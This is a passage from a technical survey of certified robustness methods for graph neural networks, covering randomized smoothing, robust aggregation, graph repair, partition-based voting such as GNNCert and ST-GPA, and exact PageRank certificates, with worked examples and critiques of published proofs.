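As in the per-node version, the votes depend mostly on each node's own features, since only one original edge in 250 survives at $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$. The program also covers only two-layer networks, because longer paths would multiply more unknowns together.

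### Which predictions survive

A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive an attack, but not which ones. In the example with three papers, c survives if the attacker deletes a–b, while a and b survive any other deletion. One prediction always survives, but the certificate does not guarantee this for any particular paper. Anyone who needs a guarantee for one node can make it the only target, which reduces the collective certificate to the per-node certificate.

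For the same reason, the certified count does not directly give the certified accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 nodes correctly and the certificate guarantees that at least 600 predictions will not change. The 400 that might change could all be correct, which would leave a certified accuracy of 40%. Schuchardt and colleagues get a better figure by using only the correct predictions as targets. This requires the true labels, so it works on a benchmark but not on unlabelled nodes in deployment.

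Sampling-based certificates also have to hold for all targets at once. Lai and colleagues adjust their error rate for the number of classes but not for the number of targets, so their 99% confidence applies to each node separately. Also adjusting for 100 targets would reduce each lead by less than one percentage point, because they draw 100,000 samples.

A method can give a collective guarantee without relying on receptive fields if it models an attack's effect on all predictions exactly. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this for an attacker who changes training labels instead of edges. The same poisoned model classifies every test node, so one attack has to work against the whole test set. The method replaces a very wide network with an equivalent support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose training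 can be written as constraints in an integer program. The result is exact in the limit of infinite width. For most architectures, worst-case accuracy levelled off at intermediate budgets, where changing more labels reduced it little further.

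## Keeping smoothed models accurate under noise

The noise that makes a certificate possible also makes the graph harder to classify. For noise that only deletes edges, the condition $p_-^{r_d}>2(1-v)$ shows the trade-off. To certify ten deletions, a model needs the following:

| Deletion probability | Vote needed | Real neighbours left out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.995% | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 99.70% | 2.4 |
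| 0.8 | 94.6% | 1.2 |

Heavier noise lowers the majority needed for a certificate, but it also leaves the model less of the graph to work with. The model often picks the wrong class, or picks the right class with too small a majority. When Lai and colleagues smoothed a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML with a deletion probability of 0.8, it misclassified 21.9% of the test nodes. It classified another 29.3% correctly, but without the vote of about 99% that a certificate for 20 deletions requires.

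The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. Any processing of a noisy copy before its vote is counted can therefore be treated as part of the base classifier, as long as it uses only the noisy copy and information the attacker cannot change. Most of the remedies below rely on this to try to raise the correct class's share of the votes without changing the theorem.

### Training on noisy graphs

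The simplest remedy is to train the base classifier on a fresh noisy copy of the graph at each step. In *CiDer*, Liang, Du and colleagues measured the effect under noise that deletes about two thirds of the edges and of the feature entries. A one-layer graph convolutional network trained on the clean Cora graph classified 17% of nodes correctly, barely better than guessing among seven classes. Training on noisy graphs raised this to 75%. On PubMed the gain was smaller, from 43% to 63%.

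This procedure trains the base classifier, while the certificate applies to the smoothed one. Bojchevski and colleagues also trained the smoothed classifier directly, by averaging over many noisy copies at every step, but saw no gain. This is probably because training runs for many steps with new noise each time, so it averages over the noise anyway. Training on single copies also penalises every wrong vote, whereas an averaged prediction can look good while a minority of votes are still wrong. That minority matters because a large certified radius requires nearly all votes to be correct.

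### Aggregation that resists outliers

An added edge gives a node one more message to combine with the others. If the node takes a mean, a single extreme message can move the result as far as the attacker likes. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replaced the mean with a weighted average called the Soft Medoid, which gives less weight to messages far from the rest:

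$$t(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\right)}$$

As the temperature $T$ grows, the average approaches the ordinary mean. As $T$ approaches zero, it becomes the medoid, the single message with the smallest total distance to all the others. In a network, the formula also includes the weights of the propagation matrix.

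In the earlier chain a–b–c, suppose the attacker links b to a fourth paper with a score of −8. Paper b now combines the scores 1, 1, 1 and −8, whose mean is −1.25. Each ordinary score has a total distance of 9 to the others, and the outlier has 27. With $T=10$, the outlier's weight drops from 25% to about 5%, and the weighted mean is 0.53. After the second layer, all three papers still have positive scores, so no prediction flips.

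Geisler and colleagues proved that the attacker can shift this average only by a bounded amount as long as the added messages carry less than half of the total weight. That does not certify a prediction, because a bounded shift may still change the class, and they did not calculate the bound. Their certificates instead come from smoothing with separate noise for edges and non-edges, and the theorem is unchanged.

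The method is weak where a node has few neighbours. If a node has a single neighbour, the two messages are equally far from each other, and the Soft Medoid weights them exactly as the mean does. Geisler and colleagues therefore combined it with graph diffusion, which adds weighted links to nodes further away and so gives each node more messages to compare. On Cora-ML they measured the average certified radius over correctly classified nodes:

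| Model | Added edges | Deleted edges | Accuracy of the base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| With graph diffusion only | 0.25 | 5.25 | 83.5% |
| With diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
| With diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% |
| SVD-GCN | 0.11 | 3.14 | 77.2% |

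At $T=1$ the addition radius is more than two and a half times that of the plain network, at the same accuracy. Lower temperatures increase robustness further but reduce accuracy. Even the best average radius is below one added edge, so lowering the temperature improves the hardest case without solving it. The two older defences did worse on additions than no defence, which fits their poor record under adaptive attacks.

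The Soft Medoid compares every pair of messages at a node, so Geisler and colleagues kept only the 64 neighbours with the largest weights. A training pass over Cora-ML still took 211 milliseconds with diffusion, compared with 5 for the plain network. Robustness to changed features also fell.

### Representations learned without labels

Contrastive learning trains a graph neural network without labels. It creates two randomly altered views of the graph and trains the network to give the same node similar representations in both views and different nodes dissimilar ones. A simple classifier then learns the task from these representations and a few labels. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) smoothed such models with noise that deletes each edge with probability $\beta$, and applied the same noise to one of the two views during training.

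Here the theorem does change. It covers $k$ added edges and requires the winner's lead over every rival to exceed $2\Delta$, with

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d}{e}}{\binom{d+k}{e}}\,\beta^k,$$

where $d$ is the number of original edges and $e$ the number that survive the noise. The factor $\beta^k$ is the probability that the noise deletes all the attacker's edges. The fraction in front of it is at most 1, so it can only make the condition stricter.

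Lin and colleagues state the theorem in terms of similarity between representations, because contrastive learning has no classes. To compute certificates, however, they estimate the probabilities from the votes of the later classifier. The encoder and classifier together then form an ordinary base classifier, so the existing certificate for deletion-only noise applies, and it requires a smaller lead. After the attack, the winning class keeps at least $\beta^k$ of its share and a rival class gains at most $1-\beta^k$, so a lead above $(1-\beta^k)/\beta^k$ is enough to certify the prediction. For ten added edges at $\beta=0.95$, the required lead is 67 percentage points, compared with at least 80 under the new theorem.

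With 200 noisy copies per prediction, Lin and colleagues certified 43.96% accuracy against ten added edges on OGB-arxiv, a large citation graph. This certificate requires $\beta^{10}$ to exceed one half, where $\beta$ is the probability that the noise deletes an edge. The noise therefore had to delete more than 93% of the edges, and the predictions must rest mostly on the papers' own features. In their separate attack tests, smoothing did not reduce accuracy on clean graphs. The smoothed model reached 79.7% on Cora, compared with 77.1% for the same contrastive method without smoothing. With uniform flip noise, accuracy on clean graphs fell well below the unsmoothed model's.

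### Repairing the noisy graph

*AuditVotes* changes neither the architecture nor the noise. Lai and colleagues instead repair each noisy copy before the base classifier sees it. They give every pair of nodes a score for how likely an edge is, using only the nodes' features. The simplest score is the share of words that two papers have in common, and the most successful one, SimAug, learns which words matter. The repair deletes edges with low scores and adds missing edges with high ones:

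$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A_{ij}=1 \text{ and } I_{ij}>\tau\\ 1 & \text{if } A_{ij}=0 \text{ and } I_{ij}>\xi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the noisy adjacency matrix and $I$ is the matrix of scores. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\xi$ follow from the flip probabilities and the density of the training graph, which determine the expected number of edges the noise adds and removes.

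The guarantee still holds after this step without a new proof. An attacker who can only change edges cannot influence the scores or the thresholds, so the repair is a fixed function of the noisy copy and can be treated as part of the base classifier. The table compares SimAug's results with those of the unrepaired baseline described earlier, under the same noise ($p_+=0$, $p_-=0.8$ for deletions and $p_+=0.2$, $p_-=0.6$ for additions).

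| Graph and attack | Clean accuracy without repair | With repair | Certified accuracy at 20 changes without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deletions | 70.0% | 73.8% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML, deletions | 78.1% | 79.3% | 48.8% | 61.4% |
| PubMed, deletions | 78.8% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Citeseer, additions | 14.7% | 70.9% | 14.7% | 70.9% |
| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0% | 75.0% | 14.0% | 71.2% |
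| PubMed, additions | out of memory | 80.0% | out of memory | 80.0% |

The large gains for additions, including the paper's headline improvement of 409% on Cora-ML, are measured against a model that the noise had already ruined. The gains of 7 to 13 points for deletions better indicate how much the repair adds to a working model.

On Citeseer and PubMed, the certified accuracy for 20 additions equals the clean accuracy, so the attacker's edges hardly matter. The original edges may hardly matter either. At this noise level, a real edge appears in 40% of the noisy copies and a false edge between two unconnected nodes appears in 20%, so the repair must rely mainly on the node features. In the repaired copies of Cora-ML, 92% of edges join papers on the same topic, compared with 85% in the original graph. A fair test would compare these results with those of a network that ignores edges, as should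 be done for any certificate that might be trivial.

When the noise was dense, repairing the graphs with SimAug cut training and certification time on Cora-ML from 9 minutes and 46 seconds to 9 minutes and 4 seconds, because the repaired graphs are sparser and the network runs faster on them. With deletion-only noise, the graphs were already sparse, and certification time rose from 21 to 58 seconds.

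Repair also helps methods that vote over fixed partitions of the edges instead of random copies. With these methods, it raised clean accuracy on Cora-ML from 68.3% to 77.0% and certified accuracy at seven changed edges from 65.1% to 74.2%.

### Discarding uncertain votes

The other half of *AuditVotes* filters votes after classification. The smoothed classifier ignores the vote from a noisy copy if the base classifier's confidence on that copy is below a threshold. The remaining votes agree more often, and Lai and colleagues give a theorem that the usual certificate still holds for any filter when computed from these votes alone.

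The proof has an error. It sorts the noisy graphs into groups by likelihood ratio, as usual, and gives each group its probability among all noisy graphs. But the vote shares are computed only over graphs that pass the filter, and the groups have different probabilities among those graphs.

A small example shows that the theorem can produce a false certificate. The noise flips each pair of nodes with probability 0.1, and the base classifier's prediction depends on one pair that has no edge. The classifier predicts A if the edge is absent from the noisy copy and B if it is present. The filter keeps every vote for A and only one in five votes for B.

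On the clean graph, 90% of copies produce a counted vote for A and 2% produce one for B. A has almost 98% of the counted votes, so the theorem certifies the prediction against one added edge. If the attacker adds the edge, it appears in 90% of copies. Then 10% of copies produce a counted vote for A and 18% produce one for B, so B wins.

Counting the discarded copies in the total, as if they had voted for an extra class, fixes this. The shares are then 90% for A and 2% for B, and the ordinary certificate correctly fails, since A might fall to 10% and B rise to 18%. The filter can still help by removing votes for rivals, but it can no longer raise the winner's share.

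The filter hardly affects the published results for additions, raising SimAug's certified accuracy on Cora-ML only from 71.2% to 71.3%. For 20 deletions, it added about five points on both Citeseer and Cora-ML, but that gain is not proven. The table above leaves out the filter.

### A denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier

Noise training requires access to the model, which the user of a finished or proprietary classifier may not have. CiDer leaves the classifier as it is, trained on clean data, and puts a separate denoiser in front of it. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse random corruption. Liang and colleagues chose the corruption to match the flip noise used for certification. The denoiser first restores the features and then uses them to restore the edges, in a single pass.

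At the noise level described above, a one-layer graph convolutional network reached 82% accuracy on Cora with the denoiser and 75% with noise training. The gap was larger on PubMed, where the same network reached 77% with the denoiser and 63% with noise training, and a one-layer graph attention network reached 78% and 48%. Under edge noise on Cora-ML, CiDer also certified more nodes at the same budgets.

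In principle the same theorem applies, since the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. But CiDer cuts out the target's neighbourhood before adding noise, and the theorem does not cover that order. If an attacker links the target to a distant node z, the neighbourhood includes z. Node z stays there even if the noise deletes the new edge, so the denoiser may put the edge back. No noisy copy made from the clean neighbourhood contains z. Adding noise to the whole graph before cutting out the neighbourhood would restore the guarantee but take more computation.

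### Features from language models

When the vote depends mainly on the features, better features should help, and a language model can represent a paper's text much more richly than a list of its words. The theorem for edge changes still holds with these features, because the attacker cannot alter them. A certificate for changed features would need different noise, since the language model's output consists of continuous numbers rather than zeros and ones.

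Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight ways of producing such features with three network architectures. In one test, an attack changed 20% of the edges before training. The table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network afterwards:

| Graph | Traditional text features | Best language-model features |
|---|---|---|
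| Cora | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| PubMed | 74.1% | 84.9% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 or later | 51.0% | 71.3% |

The recent papers matter because a language model's training data may have included the older benchmarks and their labels. Part of the advantage comes from higher initial accuracy, but the relative loss on the recent papers also shrank, from 11.6% to 4.2%. Richer features did not always help, and one language model did worse than the traditional features on Cora.

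Ma and colleagues deleted edges between papers whose language-model representations were dissimilar, which raised accuracy on the attacked PubMed graph from 84.9% to 94.2%. These figures come from particular attacks, so they are not robustness guarantees, but they do suggest a better repair step for smoothing. The existing theorem for edge changes at prediction time would still apply if the same rule were used on every noisy copy before the vote, provided that the attacker cannot edit the text.

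## Voting over fixed partitions of the graph

The defender splits the graph's edges into $k$ parts by a fixed rule, and a graph neural network's prediction on each part counts as one vote. Each edge belongs to exactly one part, so adding or deleting it can change at most one vote. The defender can therefore count the votes directly, and the certificate has no error rate $\alpha$. Randomised smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies because an attacker's edge slightly changes the probability of every copy.

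### From vote counts to a radius

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *GNNCert*, brought this idea to graphs. They use a hash function, which turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. The string for an edge consists of the identification numbers of its two nodes, with the smaller one first, and the remainder after division by $k$ gives the part:

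$$\text{part}(u,v)=h(\mathrm{id}_u\oplus \mathrm{id}_v)\bmod k.$$

Here $\oplus$ denotes string concatenation. Each part keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own edges. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class with the lower index.

The rule that assigns edges to parts must not depend on anything the attacker can change. If the defender listed the edges and assigned them to parts in turn, deleting one edge would move every later edge to a different part. If a hash assigns them instead, all the other edges stay where they were. The choice of hash function hardly matters, and Xia and colleagues found similar certified accuracy with three different ones.

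Suppose class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes. After $r$ changed edges, at most $r$ votes differ. In the worst case all of them move from $c$ to its strongest rival, which shrinks the lead by $2r$. The certified radius is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with a correction for ties:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ equals 1 if the rival has the lower number and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise.

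For example, let $k=800$, with 600 votes for the winner and 100 for the strongest rival. After 250 changes, both may have 350 votes. The radius is 250 if the winner wins ties, since the prediction then stays the same, and 249 if the rival does. The formula printed in *GNNCert* gives 250 in both cases because it omits a strict inequality that appears in the proof. Gosch and colleagues state and prove the version above.

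Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than $k/2$ changes, which is 400 for 800 parts. A larger radius therefore requires more parts, each with fewer edges. Xia and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that if one more vote could change than the bound allows, the prediction would change for some base classifier with the same vote counts.

Partitioning certifies far more changes per vote than smoothing does. Thirty unanimous parts certify up to 15 changes, while 1,000 unanimous noisy copies certify at most nine with a flip probability of 0.3 and $\alpha=0.001$.

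### Dividing the graph at prediction time

GNNCert protects graph classification against evasion. A single trained model classifies each part of the graph, and each result counts as one vote. The training data include parts of the training graphs, so that the model learns to classify sparse graphs. Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert on eight data sets with 30 parts and a graph isomorphism network. On the 63 test compounds in MUTAG, certified accuracy was 92% against one changed edge. Clean accuracy was at most three points below that of an ordinary network on six data sets, but up to 15 points below on the other two.

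GNNCert classified the MUTAG test set in 8 seconds, compared with 25 to 48 seconds for three methods based on random sampling. On a larger set of compounds, it took 22 seconds and the other methods took 9 to 75 minutes. GNNCert also had higher certified accuracy in most cases, but the comparison was not entirely fair, because the sampling methods used only 1,000 copies per graph. In addition, the method with separate noise for edges and non-edges ran with both probabilities set to 0.3, which removes its main advantage.

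*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended the approach to node classification and to attackers who add, delete or alter nodes. Its edge-based version divides the graph as GNNCert does. A node without edges in a part sends no messages there, so an injected node with three edges can change at most three votes. An injected node with 500 edges could change 500 votes, enough to overturn the result of most votes.

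Their node-based version removes this dependence on the number of edges. It treats each undirected edge $u$–$v$ as two directed edges, $u\to v$ and $v\to u$, and only the sender determines the part:

$$\text{part}(u\to v)=h(\mathrm{id}_u)\bmod k.$$

All messages from $u$ are then in one part, and in the other parts $u$ can only receive messages. Even if an attacker rewrites the features of $u$ and links it to a thousand other nodes, $u$ can influence those nodes in only one part. Each injected, deleted or altered node therefore changes at most one of a target's votes.

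A changed edge $u$–$v$ can now affect two parts, one for each direction, but any one target still loses at most one vote. In the part where $u$ sends messages, the change affects what $v$ receives, and $v$ sends nothing there, so only $v$ can lose a vote. In the other part, only $u$ can lose one. A third node can lose a vote only if both directions fall in the same part.

The argument depends on two conditions that Li and Wang do not state. First, the weight of a message must not depend on how many messages its sender sends. Otherwise, a new edge would also alter the sender's existing messages. Second, the attacker must not be able to alter the target's own features, because they appear in every part.

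To classify a whole graph, a network usually averages over all nodes, so even a node without edges affects the result. In the node-based version, Li and Wang therefore keep in each part only the nodes assigned to it.

### How much the votes depend on the edges

Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification at a budget of 200 changes. Their method certified PubMed in 45 seconds, while node-aware bi-smoothing with 50,000 noisy copies took almost 17 hours. An ordinary network takes 0.02 seconds to classify the same nodes.

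On citation graphs, such radii follow almost automatically from the design. A radius of 200 requires at least 400 parts. With 400 parts, a paper with six neighbours has edges in at most six and is isolated in at least 394. The same model classifies every part, and where the paper is isolated it uses only the paper's own features, so it gives the same answer in all 394. The lead is then at least 388 votes and the radius at least 193, whatever the model has learned.

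More generally, if a node has fewer than $k/2$ neighbours, the voting classifier returns what the model predicts from that node's features alone. The certificate is correct, but the prediction it certifies does not use the edges. With 30 parts, this applies to every node with fewer than 15 neighbours, which includes most papers in Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed.

Edges influence classification more in denser graphs. Li and Wang also tested Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products in which an edge means that customers often buy two products together. The average product has about 50 neighbours, and when the graph is divided into 80 parts, the edges to those neighbours fall into about 38 of the parts. Accuracy dropped from 72% to 68%, and the time to classify the test nodes rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds. The node-based version could certify up to 50 changes, but certifying that many requires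 at least 100 parts.

Lai and colleagues later ran the edge-based version on the same graph with 100 parts. Clean accuracy was 84.2%, with 83.4% certified at 20 changes. This is far above Li and Wang's 68%. The reason is unclear, since Lai and colleagues say they followed the same set-up. Their repair step, which here adds edges between products with similar features, raised both clean and certified accuracy further. As with smoothing, the repair step leaves the certificate unchanged.

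In graph classification, every edge of the graph contributes to some part, so the votes depend on more than a single node's features. Li and Wang tested this on 18,103 functions from C and C++ programs, where the task is to detect security flaws. Nodes are statements, and edges show how control and data pass between them. The edge-based version certified up to 24 changed edges, and accuracy fell from 70% to 69%. About 60% of the functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would be right 60% of the time.

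The hash uses node identifiers to assign edges to parts, so the guarantee requires that an attack leave the identifiers of existing nodes unchanged. This can fail for program code. If nodes are numbered in the order of the statements, inserting one line renumbers all the later nodes and moves their edges to other parts. Li and Wang mention this problem for tasks that compare two programs, but it could also affect their own test.

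### Training a separate model on each part

The methods above cover only evasion. One model casts all the votes, so poisoned edges that alter its weights may alter every vote. Protection against poisoning therefore requires a separate model for each part.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) present PGNNCert in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. They divide the training graph, train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A poisoned edge changes the training data of only one classifier. The others keep the same weights and cast the same votes, provided that training is fully repeatable, including its random starting values. The radius formula stays the same. For graph classification, the edge-based version also removes isolated nodes from each part, because they would otherwise count in the average over the whole graph.

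The node-based version now pays twice for an edge. In prediction, the two directions of $u$–$v$ affect two different targets. In training, each direction may change the weights of the classifier for its part, and both classifiers then vote on every target. For node classification, the costs are:

| Method | Attack | Votes lost per changed edge | Votes lost per injected node |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert, edge-based | evasion | 1 | 1 per edge of the node |
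| AGNNCert, node-based | evasion | 1 | 1 |
| PGNNCert, edge-based | poisoning | 1 | 1 per edge of the node |
| PGNNCert, node-based | poisoning | 2 | 1 |

Injected nodes must have no training labels. Gosch and colleagues conclude that PGNNCert's claimed guarantee against changed features holds only for graph classification. Every part contains all the nodes, so changing the features of one labelled node could alter every classifier.

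Li and colleagues used 50 parts for node classification and 60 for graph classification, and certified budgets of up to 25 and 30 respectively, the maximum of $k/2$ for $k$ parts. With 60 parts on Cora-ML, the node-based version had a clean accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a budget of 25. The budget is measured in lost votes, so it covers 25 injected nodes but only 12 edges. An actual poisoning attack with 40 changes reduced accuracy only to 66.1%.

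For graph classification, they compared PGNNCert with bagging on random samples of the training graphs. PROTEINS and DD are both sets of protein structures with two classes:

| Data set | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 5 edges | At 10 edges | At 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS | edge-based | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS | node-based | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
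| DD | bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD | edge-based | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD | node-based | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly beats bagging, but none of the certified accuracies at ten edges reaches the 50% that a model could guarantee by always giving the more common answer.

Training takes $k$ times as long as training a single network of the same size, but the $k$ classifiers are independent, so they can train in parallel.

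### The objection from sparsity

Gosch and colleagues argue that simple partitioning does not work for node classification because graphs are too sparse to divide. In image classification, splitting 50,000 training images into 1,000 parts still leaves 50 images in each, and the resulting classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels. Splitting Cora-ML's largest component into 50 parts leaves only about 160 edges in each, and the average node has 0.11 neighbours.

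On Cora-ML, connections practically disappear when the graph is divided into more than about 50 parts. At about 30 parts, the voting classifier is already less accurate than a network that ignores edges, which makes any structural certificate trivial.

They also ran the published code for the node-based version of PGNNCert on its original data splits, with 60 parts. The edge-free network did better on every data set, so they call PGNNCert's structural guarantees vacuous. Li and colleagues compared their method with smoothing and bagging but not with a model that ignores edges.

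The edge counts support the objection for node classification on citation graphs. A target with six neighbours is isolated in at least 54 of 60 parts, and most of each classifier's training nodes are isolated too. The objection may not hold for graph classification, which Gosch and colleagues did not test, or for graphs with many edges per node.

### Adding predicted edges to each part

Their own method, Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), makes each part denser before the final training. For every part, the procedure is:

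1. Train a first network on the part's few edges, using all the node features and training labels.
2. Record how confident this network is in each class for each node.
3. Add edges between the pairs of nodes that are most likely to belong to the same class, according to the sum of their confidence scores.
4. Train a second network on the real and predicted edges together, and let it cast the part's vote.

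The number of predicted edges is a multiple, up to 20, of the number in the original graph. The parts are therefore much denser than the original graph, which reduces the effect of wrongly predicted edges.

The proof still holds because each part's predicted edges depend only on that part's real edges and on the features and labels, which this attacker cannot change. A poisoned edge may corrupt the first network in its part and produce thousands of bad predicted edges there, but it can affect only that part's vote. If the defender predicted edges from the whole graph and then divided them, a single poisoned edge could affect every part.

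Gosch and colleagues hash the features of an edge's two nodes instead of the nodes' numbers, so the order of the nodes does not matter. This only works if the attacker cannot change the features, because changing them would move edges between parts.

With 800 parts, the method can certify up to 400 changed edges, or 5% of the edges in Cora-ML. Clean accuracy was typically between 70% and 80%, and a similar improvement appeared with three different architectures. The accuracies of two ordinary models show how much room there is for a useful guarantee:

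| Graph | Network that ignores edges | Graph convolutional network, no partition |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Gosch and colleagues show only the part of each certified accuracy curve that lies above the edge-free network's accuracy. On Cora-ML, an ordinary graph convolutional network gains less than five points of accuracy from the edges, so the meaningful part of the guarantee is narrow. The PubMed baseline may also be too low. Li and Wang's voting classifier reached 81% to 84% accuracy on that graph, although its predictions for most nodes depend only on the node's own features.

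A stricter baseline would apply the same self-training without any real edges. A network could learn from features and labels alone, predict edges between nodes of the same likely class, and train a second network on those edges, so changes to the graph's real edges could never affect the result. With 800 parts, a part of Cora-ML has only about ten real edges, so ST-GPA's voters are close to this baseline. Gosch and colleagues compare their method only with a plain edge-free network, so their results do not separate the gain from real edges from the gain from self-training.

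It is also unknown how close the certificates are to the true robustness. An attack designed for a single graph convolutional network hardly affected the 800 voters, but it did not account for the partition. Gosch and colleagues describe designing an attack for such voting as an open problem.

### Poisoned labels

The same construction also works against an attacker who changes training labels. The hash then divides the labels instead of the edges, and every part keeps the whole graph. On Cora-ML, which has seven classes, using 80 parts leaves about ten labels in each, and the simple voting classifier is only about 40% accurate.

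ST-GPA first spreads the known labels along the edges to nearby nodes and keeps the 50 most certain new labels per class. A network trained on these then adds its most confident predictions to the labels. This restores clean accuracy to around 80%. Using more than 100 parts is impractical on Cora-ML because some parts would have no labels.

Defending against poisoned edges and labels together is harder because the defender has to divide both. On the smaller graphs, this limits the method to around ten parts, and Gosch and colleagues report hardly any usable guarantee there against even one poisoned edge or label. The larger PubMed graph allows 200 or more parts.

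### Limits on size and type of graph

Predicting edges is slow. When the number of predicted edges equals the number of original ones, one part takes 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML, 9.3 on PubMed and 67.8 on OGB-arxiv, with one older graphics card and a single processor core for the edge prediction. For 800 parts, the totals are 25 minutes, two hours and 15 hours. In practice the method usually adds many more edges than this, and Gosch and colleagues say that the structural certificate does not scale effectively to OGB-arxiv. The label certificate needs no predicted edges and does scale effectively to that dataset.

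ST-GPA also assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. On artificial graphs with 774 nodes, it began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results above 70%. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. In a network where fraudsters mostly trade with honest customers, the predicted edges would connect the wrong nodes. The certificate would remain valid, but the defender would need a different way to predict edges for the votes to be accurate.

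## Exact certificates for PageRank-based networks

Smoothing and voting treat the network largely as a black box. Bojchevski and Günnemann also use its weights, which lets them compute the worst allowed graph for one family of models. If the prediction stays the same on that graph, it is safe on every allowed graph, and if it changes, the graph is a successful attack.

### Margins as weighted sums

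PageRank is a measure of a node's importance, best known for ranking web pages. A random walker follows the links of a graph, and a node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there. In personalised PageRank, the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to a fixed node $t$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of outgoing edge counts, the shares for a walker that restarts at $t$ are row $t$ of

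$$\Pi=(1-\alpha)\left(I-\alpha D^{-1}A\right)^{-1}.$$

Most of the experiments use $\alpha=0.85$, so the walker takes between five and six steps on average before it jumps back. (On their poster, Bojchevski and Günnemann use $\alpha$ for the probability of jumping back instead.)

The network they certify is a variant of PPNP, the model that APPNP approximates. A neural network first computes class scores $H_u$ for each node $u$ from that node's features alone, and $\Pi$ then mixes these scores across the graph. For a predicted class $y$ and a rival $c$, let $s_u=H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}$. The margin at $t$ is

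$$m(t)=\sum_u \Pi_{tu}\,s_u .$$

Changing an edge alters the weights $\Pi_{tu}$ but not any $s_u$. The original PPNP uses a symmetric propagation matrix, in which an edge's weight depends on the number of edges at both ends. Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced it with $\Pi$, where the weight of each step depends only on the number of edges at the node the walker leaves, and report similar accuracy.

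A node's margin also equals $(1-\alpha)$ times its own score plus $\alpha$ times the average margin of the nodes it points to. For example, suppose the target $t$ has a score of 0.2 and a single edge, which leads to node a with a score of 1. Nodes b and c each have a score of −1. Every node except $t$ has only a self-loop, so its margin equals its own score. The attacker can only add the edges t→b and t→c.

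| Edges added | Average margin of the nodes $t$ points to | Margin of $t$ at $\alpha=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.88 |
| t→b | 0 | 0.03 |
| t→b and t→c | −1/3 | −0.25 |

The prediction is certified for a budget of one edge. For a budget of two, the last row is a successful attack.

This depends on which edges are fragile. If the attacker could instead add a→b, that single edge would lower the margin of a to −0.48 and the margin of $t$ to −0.38. The edge does more damage than two edges at $t$ because a walker that reaches a keeps returning to it through the self-loop and may leave for b each time.

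### Finding the worst graph as a reward problem

Suppose the walker collects a reward of $r_u=-s_u$ whenever it visits node $u$. Its average reward is then the negative of the margin, so the attacker wants to set the fragile edges to maximize this reward. This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. The nodes are the states, and the action at each node is to choose which of its fragile outgoing edges to switch on.

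Researchers had already studied this problem for web pages. Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, proved that the highest PageRank a page could have when some links might or might not exist can be computed in polynomial time. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, extended this to general rewards. A node with 20 fragile edges has over a million possible actions, but they showed that a short list of inequalities describes all the resulting step probabilities. The problem can therefore still be solved in polynomial time as long as no constraint links the choices at different nodes.

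### Policy iteration step by step

Bojchevski and Günnemann solve the problem with policy iteration, which starts with any allowed graph and repeatedly improves it. Let $x_i$ be the total reward a walker expects to collect from node $i$ onwards before it jumps back. With a local budget $b_v$ at each node, the algorithm is:

1. Choose any set $W$ of fragile edges to flip, for example none.
2. Flip the edges in $W$ to get the graph $\tilde A$, and solve the linear system $(I-\alpha\tilde D^{-1}\tilde A)\,x=r$.
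3. For every fragile edge from $i$ to $j$, compute the gain from flipping it:
$$\ell_{ij}=(1-2A_{ij})\left(x_j-\frac{x_i-r_i}{\alpha}\right).$$
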